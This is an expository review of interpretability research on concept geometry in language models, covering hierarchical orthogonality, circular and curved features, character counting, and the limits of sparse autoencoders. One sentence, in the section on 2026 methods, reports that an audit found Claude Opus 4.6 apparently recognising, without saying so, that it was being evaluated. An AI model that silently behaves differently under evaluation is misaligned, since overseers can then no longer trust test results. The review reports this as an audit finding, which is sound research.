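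The random concepts fail the held-out test. They do have right angles when the vectors are estimated from all the words, so a large part of the objection holds. Park et al. attribute those right angles to the nesting, since every word in the child's list is also in the parent's. To break the nesting, they drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each concept, so some of the words used to estimate the "bird" vector were no longer used for the "animal" vector. The shuffled vectors then lost their right angles, while the original ones kept them.

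The drop is about as large as expected, since plain averages of random vectors should give a cosine of −0.24 when the child is half the size of its parent. The original vectors don't show this drop because any large sample of bird words gives nearly the same average. The sampling test is therefore nearly a second version of the held-out test. It is good evidence that the members of a category have something in common, but weaker evidence for the right angles, which averaging tends to produce anyway. A stricter test would estimate parent and child from lists with no words in common.

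The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so a random split for the held-out test can put "dog" among the training words and "Dogs" among the test words. "Dogs" may then score well only because it resembles "dog". If every word had four forms, and any two forms of a word had a cosine of 0.5, held-out words would score about half as much as training words even in a random category. The shuffle doesn't control for this, because it also separates "dog" from "Dogs". It would be better to keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

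Neither nesting nor spelling variants can explain the similarity between siblings, because birds and mammals have few if any words in common. Park et al. present this similarity as a prediction of their theory, because both vectors contain the vector for "animal", but the theory doesn't strictly require it. In the toy example with sparrows and dogs, the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" were (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0). These are orthogonal because the steps away from "animal" point in opposite directions, which offsets the similarity from the part they share. The sibling result is better taken as direct evidence that Gemma-2B gives similar vectors to words from neighbouring categories.

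### Random parents and single words

Park et al. also tried replacing each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine moved far from zero, and they took this as a sign that the right angles were not just a by-product of having many dimensions. Lee and colleagues consider the contrast largely trivial. If r is the random parent and c the child, then

r · (c − r) = r · c − ‖r‖² ≈ −‖r‖²

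because two unrelated vectors have an inner product close to zero. If r and c are equally long, the cosine is about −0.71. Purely random vectors would give the same result, so this baseline cannot distinguish a trained model from random numbers.

Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart used the same kind of baseline in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They estimated each concept from a separate 70 per cent sample, and random parents gave cosines well away from zero. True parents gave nearly right angles, which is informative because shuffled vectors don't produce them under this sampling, but the comparison with random parents adds little. They also got both results without a language model, using vectors computed from a simple model of which words occur together.

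Nava and Wyart ran a better control on small WordNet trees of 15 concepts, each represented by a single word. They compared the pattern of similarities among the 15 word vectors with the pattern their theory predicts from the tree, then repeated the comparison after randomly shuffling the vectors among the words. In Gemma 2B, the true assignment matched the tree substantially better than the shuffled one. Nested lists cannot create these similarities, because no concept's vector is an average over a list. The conclusion also held without whitening.

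### Which claims survive

Random categories form polytopes too, so the polytopes are not evidence that a model has organised its concepts in any particular way. The right angles between a parent and the steps to its children are weak evidence on their own, because nested lists of random words also produce them when the estimates use every word.

The claim that related words share a component in Gemma-2B's vectors has much better support. A category's vector generalises to words that weren't used to estimate it, although spelling variants may inflate that result. Sibling categories have similar vectors, and the similarity disappears when the words are shuffled. The tests on unseen branches in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* also support the claim, and they don't depend on right angles.

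## Are some concepts circles or curves rather than directions?

The days of the week form a cycle. Suppose a model stored the day as a position along one direction, from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6. Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart, although they are neighbours, and moving to the next day would mean adding 1, except on Sunday, when it would mean subtracting 6. Seven orthogonal directions, one per day, would avoid this jump but lose the order, because every day would be equally far from every other. On a circle, which takes two dimensions, moving to the next day is always the same rotation, a seventh of a full turn.

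A concept that takes two numbers to describe may still be two separate features. Latitude and longitude, for example, can count as separate if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1 however we rotate the axes, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y. It also can't be split into parts that never occur together, because many of its points would then have to lie on one straight line, and a line crosses a circle at most twice.

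### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary items that point in similar directions, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, one group placed the seven days in order around a circle. Other groups did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger open-weight model, also had circles for days and months.

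A circle would make calendar sums easy. To find the day two days after Saturday, put Monday at 0° and add 360°/7, or about 51.4°, for each later day. Saturday is then at 257.1°, which is the point (−0.223, −0.975). Two days are a turn of t = 102.9°, and a turn moves any point (x, y) to

(x cos t − y sin t, x sin t + y cos t)

For Saturday the result is (1, 0), which is Monday. The end of the week needs no special treatment.

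Engels and colleagues gave three models all the sums of this kind with up to seven days or twelve months.

| Model | Correct weekday sums (of 49) | Correct month sums (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the sums even though it has the circles. For the other two models, the researchers tested whether the circle affects the answer. They moved the starting day's vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced the part of the vector outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. When they tried points all over the plane in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

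These interventions show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. The model combines the two numbers at layer 18, but a circle of months doesn't reliably appear at that position until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the internal state from a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model usually output the sum, such as 14 (or, oddly, 114), and never a month. When the number added was no more than one full cycle, most of the model's errors came from sums that passed the end of the cycle, which a rotation would handle as easily as any other.

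### A ring or seven points?

Seven points on a circle, one for each day of the week, are not enough to show that the positions between them have meaning. Engels and colleagues found a hint that they do in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits smooth curves, or manifolds, through such points and reports that distances along the curves match differences in the model's predictions.

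Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays are seven separate states. They moved Llama 3.1 8B's weekday vector around the ring in equal steps. At layer 2, each step changed later predictions only a little near a day and much more between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the predictions changed more smoothly, which may explain the earlier finding. Clock times shifted the weekdays by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

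Gupta and colleagues also had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves on a given day. Moving the day's vector halfway to its neighbour's changed the predicted hour by about a minute, while moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the vector moved along the line from one day towards the ring's centre rather than around the ring. The case against a continuous ring is therefore strong for weekdays, though it may not apply to continuous quantities.

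### Places, dates and straight-line probes

The best-known early study of continuous quantities seemed to support the view that models represent them along straight lines. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 84 per cent of the variation in the death years of historical figures, but only 36 per cent of the variation in coordinates within New York City. More flexible, non-linear probes did hardly better.

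Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could succeed even if the model stored only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the training labels. So they left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The probes then put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right positions. The average error more than doubled, though it stayed far below the level expected by chance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model itself has spatial features.

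A linear probe can succeed even when the representation is curved, just as height alone tells you how far up a spiral staircase you are. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) returned to the same data with Llama 2 7B and tested which functions of the year a linear probe can recover, beyond the year itself. The year was among the easiest to recover, and so were functions that pick out single decades. For places in the United States, a probe could recover functions that pick out individual states. A linear probe couldn't pick out single decades if the years lay on a straight line, so they must lie on a curve. Modell could also push the model towards a chosen release year by adding vectors from this curve to a title's representation, though success varied by layer and decade.

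### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a model uses a curve. It examines Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much of the text that models train on, such as emails and source code, has a fixed line width. To predict where a line breaks, the model has to count the characters so far, compare the count with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits. But its input is a sequence of tokens, and nothing in it marks how many characters each token contains. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting the breaks with high probability.

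A linear probe recovers the character count almost perfectly after layer 1, but here too it doesn't reveal that the counts lie along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages, and within them the counts formed a twisting curve. Several attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, produce the curve together by each adding a nearly straight piece.

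The model also stores the previous line's width on a second curve, at the token that ended that line. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two curves. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and an earlier token's vector by another, and the inner product of the results determines how much information flows between the tokens. Before this multiplication, the vectors for a count and the matching width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of about 0.25. The boundary head's matrices twist the curves so that each count aligns almost exactly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

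One attention head isn't enough to tell how much space is left, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Several heads with different offsets together give a distinct signal for each remaining length. Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

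To check that the model relies on the curve, Gurnee and colleagues erased the dimensions that hold the count. Predictions got much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. They also took a line that had reached 42 characters, with "aluminum" as the next word, and substituted the average vectors for other counts. Doing this in just the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They also produced a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, into the prompt. Some of the counting heads also respond to these characters, so the insertion drew their attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

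### Why the curve ripples

A curve can keep the values of a count further apart than a straight line can, although a line would seem simpler. A model keeps its vectors at similar lengths, which limits how long the line can be, so 150 points on it would be crowded together. A curve that winds through several dimensions can be much longer without going further from the origin.

The table shows how far apart neighbouring counts can be in three arrangements if no vector is longer than one. The last arrangement combines three circles of equal size. The counts go round the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times.

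| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three circles combined | 6 | 0.090 |

The straight line can be at most 2 long, however many dimensions there are. The winding curve keeps neighbours nearly seven times as far apart as the line does, but the similarities between its points are less orderly. As two counts move apart, their cosine falls from 1 to about −0.4, rises to about zero, then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found this rippling pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a simulation of points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its near neighbours and repels the rest.

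Curvature also helps a model compare quantities. When an attention head rotates one curve to line up with another, their inner product peaks where the quantities match. If each quantity were a single number, the inner product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing with both.

### Distance along a curve

Because of the ripples, the straight-line distance between two points can misrepresent how closely the concepts are related. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose measuring along the curve. They assume that, for nearby values of a concept, the cosine depends only on the distance d between the values:

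cosine ≈ 1 − c d²

Here c is a positive constant. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the vectors are about √(2c) × d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of a path along the curve is always √(2c) times the distance covered in the concept. The assumption applies only to nearby pairs, so the ripples don't affect this theorem.

The theory held up well for dates of the year in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, where path lengths and calendar distances correlated at 0.97. Colours fitted a colour wheel less well. Years in GPT-2 small were in nearly perfect order but unevenly spaced. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 by using the scale log(2019 − year), on which 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The scale is plausible because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but they adopted it only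 after the even scale had failed.

### Does this refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong version almost certainly false for models of this type. But "linear" can also mean that each concept keeps to a small flat subspace and that the contributions of different concepts add up. Modell and colleagues write this as

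Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x)

where Ψ(x) is the model's vector for a text x, ρ_f(x) is how strongly feature f is present, and v_f(x) is a vector of length one in the feature's own subspace. In the one-dimensional reading, v_f never changes. In the wider reading, it can move around a circle or along a curve. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, consider curved manifolds outside the hypothesis because it concerns directions, while distances on a manifold also carry meaning. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that the circle of months is compatible even with the one-dimensional reading of the hypothesis, because a circle can arise when a network squeezes separate one-dimensional features into too few dimensions. The weekday ring fits this explanation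 well, since each of its seven spokes is a direction. The paper concedes that features that encode coordinates may be exceptions, because doubling such a vector changes the value instead of making the concept more strongly present.

The character count is therefore a better counterexample than the weekdays. Even there, ten dictionary features, each active over a range of counts, closely reproduce the curve, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent. They prefer the curve because it makes the comparison of count and width much easier to understand. The idea that every concept has its own single direction fails. The wider reading still holds, but it rules out much less, since it allows almost any shape that fits in a small subspace.

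### Finding curves automatically

Most of these studies began with a quantity that the researchers already had in mind. Modell's probe needs examples labelled with years or coordinates. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compares candidate shapes that someone has to propose, such as a circle for calendar dates. Engels and colleagues, however, found their circles without labels, by grouping dictionary items that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues show that this method can miss a curve, because items that cover different stretches of it may point in quite different directions.

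They group items by when they are active instead. Let s_i be +1 if item i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. They fit a model from physics, the Ising model, to the pattern of activity:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

h_i accounts for how often item i is active, and J_ij measures how strongly items i and j are linked, controlling for the other items. Items that jointly span a manifold tend to be active together, so J_ij is positive. If each item covers its own stretch of the manifold, the others tend to be inactive when one is active, so J_ij is negative. A strongly positive or strongly negative J_ij therefore suggests that the two items share a manifold.

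In Llama 3.1 8B, this method cleanly separated the known groups for colours, days and temperatures, while similarity of direction did not. Without labels, it recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround because many dictionary items respond to several things at once, which blurs the groups.

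## Can concepts be found without naming them in advance?

A probe needs labelled examples, so it will miss any category that people have no word for. Engels and colleagues found their circles without labels by starting from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. If such a dictionary listed the categories a model uses, researchers could read the model's ontology from it instead of checking the model against WordNet.

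### More properties than dimensions

Many neurons, the network's individual computing units, respond to several unrelated things, although researchers had first hoped that each neuron would stand for only one (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

The usual explanation is superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore represent far more properties than it has dimensions, if some overlap between them does no harm. Take three properties in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

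bird = (1, 0), French = (−0.5, 0.87), poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about a bird might have the vector (2, 0). Its inner product with the bird direction is 2, and with each of the others it is −1. If we treat negative values as zero, only "bird" is left, which is correct. A French text about a bird has a vector equal to twice the bird direction plus twice the French direction, or (1, 1.73). Its inner products with the three directions are 1, 1 and −2, so both properties are detected, but at half their real strength.

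Superposition therefore works best when few properties are present at once. That is normal in language, since any one property, such as being about birds, is absent from most passages. Overlaps can also be much smaller in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions instead of two.

### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover such directions from a model's vectors alone. It processes each vector x in three steps.

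1. The encoder compares x with every item in a large dictionary and adds an adjustable threshold for each item. A function σ then sets negative results to zero: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).
2. The result, f(x), is the sparse code. It has one number per dictionary item, and nearly all of them are zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each item's vector by its number in the code and adds up the results: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

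Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity in the code. Researchers usually fix the length of every dictionary vector at one, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the codes tiny and the vectors long. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest numbers in the code.

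Suppose that the encoder and the decoder both use the three directions above, with thresholds of zero and λ = 0.1.

| Text | Vector x | Code (bird, French, poetry) | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, about a bird | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| French, about a bird | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.2 |

The network receives no labels for birds or French. It would learn directions for them only if those directions allowed accurate reconstruction with few active items. Researchers call the items in a trained dictionary "features".

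In 2023 Anthropic researchers applied the method to a one-layer model. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Their larger dictionary had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

### Where the labels come from

A new feature is identified only by its position in a list, so someone has to work out what it responds to. People can do this by reading the texts that activate it most, but a dictionary can have millions of features. Researchers therefore show these texts to a language model and ask it for a short description of the feature.

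Another prompt then tests the description. In the original method, simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that take less. In detection, the model picks out the texts on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. Researchers often report the probability that the model ranks a true case above a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

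Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score requires a trained model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, open-weight models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained some dictionaries on the trained models and others on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that no token had a consistent representation. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test labels for 100 features sampled from each dictionary.

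In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks had similar fuzzing scores, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, features from the random networks scored lower. One feature from a random network was active on the word "tasks" in all three of its listed examples, but its label described nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", which sounds like a concept.

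A random network can produce such features because its input is still words. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of the properties present and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so a sparse autoencoder can still recover z. Real layers are more complicated, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve this sparse structure or also add to it.

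The researchers also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using entropy, which is 0 bits for a single token and 3 bits for eight equally active ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features covered many tokens and still fitted their labels. In random networks the spread stayed low. Earlier work on chess-playing models had also found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The experiment therefore discredits the average label score as evidence of learned concepts, because a feature can score highly whether it responds to the category "bird" or only to the word "bird". The researchers don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

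### One dictionary or many?

Features split as the dictionary gets bigger. In the one-layer model, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text in a larger dictionary. If features were the model's real categories, a big enough dictionary should list them all, and enlarging it further should not change them. Splitting might still seem helpful for finding an ontology, since a broad feature in a small dictionary could be the parent of several narrow ones in a large dictionary.

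Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives what they call canonical units, which would be unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 small and used two existing ones for Gemma 2 2B. First they added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the dictionaries overlap and the combined one counts the same information twice.

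Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's error increased by about half as much. Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features, and their errors don't come only from categories that are too coarse.

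Large dictionaries can also fail by assigning features to combinations of concepts instead of the concepts themselves. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, but a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one active feature per object. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine features, although they contain no new information.

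Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature vectors of a large GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had to rebuild each vector from about four of 2,304 coarser components.

| Feature | Some of its components |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists; famous people; astronomy; German; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports; sports leagues; Ireland; words starting with R |
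| Android | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

Given only descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The components account for 55 per cent of the variance in the feature vectors, and they resemble the features of ordinary dictionaries of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task, though they studied only two small models and no very large dictionaries.

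An ontology can include divisible concepts. People have a concept of Einstein even though they know he was a scientist, and the components look a little like an intension. But the components relate to the feature in different ways. Rugby is a kind of sport, people play it in Ireland, and its name starts with R. The dictionary doesn't distinguish hypernymy from a loose association or a fact about spelling, so someone has to add those relations afterwards.

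### General features with holes in them

Hierarchies cause another problem for sparse autoencoders. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using first letters, because it is clear which words start with S. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

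The "short" feature still carried the information about the letter. Its vector pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as closely as the general feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature, but made little difference if the researchers first removed its "starts with S" component. They call this absorption because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

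This happens because of how the penalty is calculated. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", respectively. The model's vector for the word "short" is p + c, and the relevant part of its vector for other S-words is p. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct these vectors perfectly.

| Dictionary | Code for "short" | Penalty for "short", divided by λ |
|---|---|---|
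| p and c | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses fewer active features because its general feature does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this effect, called absorption, in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. It occurred in every dictionary they tested, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

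The same incentive should exist throughout WordNet's hierarchy, where every canary is a bird and every bird is an animal. In the geometry of Park et al., the vector for "bird" already contains the vector for "animal", so one feature can easily represent both. A dictionary could then have a feature that is plausibly labeled "animal" but is inactive on birds, which would make its extension wrong. Chanin and colleagues tested only spelling, so how often this happens with categories like "animal" is an open question.

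As one remedy, they suggest building a hierarchy into the dictionary, though they didn't test it. In hierarchical sparse coding, a method that Jenatton and colleagues described in 2011, the items form a tree. For each item, the penalty adds the combined length of its own code and the codes of everything below it. If "short" sits below "starts with S", the first dictionary now has a penalty of √(1² + 1²) + 1, or 2.41, and the second has √(0² + 2) + √2, or 2.83. Complete absorption therefore no longer lowers the penalty. Partial absorption still does, because tilting the "short" vector partway towards p reduces the penalty to about 2.30, but the general feature then stays active on "short". Someone also has to fix the shape of the tree before training, which removes some of the freedom that the method was supposed to provide.

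### Do simple probes do better?

Chanin and colleagues compared linear probes for a word's first letter with the best-matching sparse autoencoder features from every Gemma 2 2B dictionary they examined, and no dictionary matched the probes. Features in very sparse dictionaries missed many words that start with the letter, while those in less sparse dictionaries also picked up many other words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which released the dictionaries, has also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

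Defenders of sparse autoencoders can answer that this comparison favours the probe, which learned from thousands of labelled words, while the sparse autoencoder had no labels and had to represent everything else in the text with the same limited capacity. A 2025 position paper recommends using sparse autoencoders "to discover unknowns". On this view, a researcher might first notice a feature like "make sure" in a dictionary and then train a probe to detect it more reliably. This answer is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that features are dependable classifiers, which absorption makes hard to defend anyway.

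### How features relate to each other

A dictionary is a flat list, while an ontology also needs relations. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested whether features are independent of each other by studying relations among directions. They had named these directions in advance, so their study doesn't discover new concepts.

Kozlowski and Boutyline used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. For each of 32 scales, they built a direction in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. To build each direction, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and great–terrible, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. Words' positions along the direction correlated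 with people's ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

The directions were far from orthogonal. Across the 496 pairs formed by the 32 scales, the cosine between two directions closely tracked how strongly people's ratings on the two scales correlated. If the directions had been orthogonal and equally long, the first three principal components would have explained about 9 per cent of their variance. The first three actually explained more than 45 per cent in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger one. Psychologists have long found that three broad dimensions summarise human ratings of this kind: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. In the models, only the first component clearly matched its human counterpart, although the three together spanned a space similar to the human one.

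Kozlowski and Boutyline measured overlaps with ordinary cosines, and another way of measuring angles could give different sizes. But the choice of measure alone is unlikely to reproduce the pattern in the survey. The overlaps also affected what the models wrote. When the researchers pushed the vector for "piano" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to call a piano soft. Across pairs of scales, the size and direction of these side effects followed the cosines. The effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, where all steering had less influence.

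If "beautiful" and "soft" overlap because people associate them, the overlap is part of what the model has learned about both words, and a dictionary that lists them as separate items leaves it out. But the overlap is again association rather than hypernymy, since softness isn't a kind of beauty.

### What laboratories use in 2026

The leading laboratories have moved away from the goal of a complete dictionary. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but in the year before the update it prioritized safety work that could produce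 benefits within about 18 months.

Sparse autoencoders are still in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and introduced a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. But other methods are now used for some of the same purposes. One is the Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. An improved version, which Anthropic described in October, fits separate maps to different clusters of internal vectors and gives little weight to those that produce poor readings.

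*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that replaces the dictionary's sparse code with ordinary text. One copy of a model turns an internal vector into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to recognise, without saying so, that it was being evaluated.

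This training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with independent methods. A description can express relations that a list of features can't, such as who did what to whom. But descriptions don't provide a fixed set of units to arrange into an ontology.

Some researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, now doubt that a separate dictionary was needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, including a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reports that changing that model's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99 per cent. In *Neurons as an Interpretable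 Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to language models, whose neurons they find sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the research is disputed. The research also concerns the activity of neurons, whereas most of the experiments above, including those by Leask, Heap, Chanin and their colleagues, decomposed the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Readable neurons would give researchers units that don't depend on dictionary size, which would answer one of Leask and colleagues' objections. Researchers would still have to show which of those units stand for categories and which categories fall under which.

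## Can a symbolic ontology be read out of a language model?

Unlike a dictionary of features, an explicit ontology names its categories, states how they relate, and lets a program check what follows logically from those statements. The most ambitious example is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand as statements in logic. Many developers now use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard format for such statements.

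Suppose someone writes in OWL that every canary is a bird, that every bird is an animal, and that nothing is both a bird and a mammal. A program called a reasoner can then derive that every canary is an animal. If someone adds that Tweety is both a canary and a mammal, the reasoner reports a contradiction and can identify the statements that cause it. Neither step is possible with vectors until someone decides which geometric relation counts as "is a kind of".

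Explicit ontologies can take a lot of work to build. *YAGO 4.5* (2023) describes a large public knowledge base that takes part of its taxonomy from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. Wikidata's taxonomy had grown piecemeal, so the developers had to disentangle many of its branches. If a language model has learned a usable ontology from its training text, reading it out could save much of this work. Researchers have tried to extract one from a model's vectors and from its answers.

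### Building concepts from a table

Formal concept analysis starts with a table of objects and attributes.

| Object | Flies | Has feathers | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Bat | yes | no | no |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, and the set must include every object that has those attributes. For example, the penguin and the eagle both have feathers and lay eggs, so every concept that contains the penguin also contains the eagle. This table gives exactly four concepts.

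| Objects (extension) | Shared attributes (intension) | Possible name |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle, penguin, bat | none | animal |
| Eagle, penguin | feathers, eggs | bird |
| Eagle, bat | flies | flying animal |
| Eagle | flies, feathers, eggs | flying bird |

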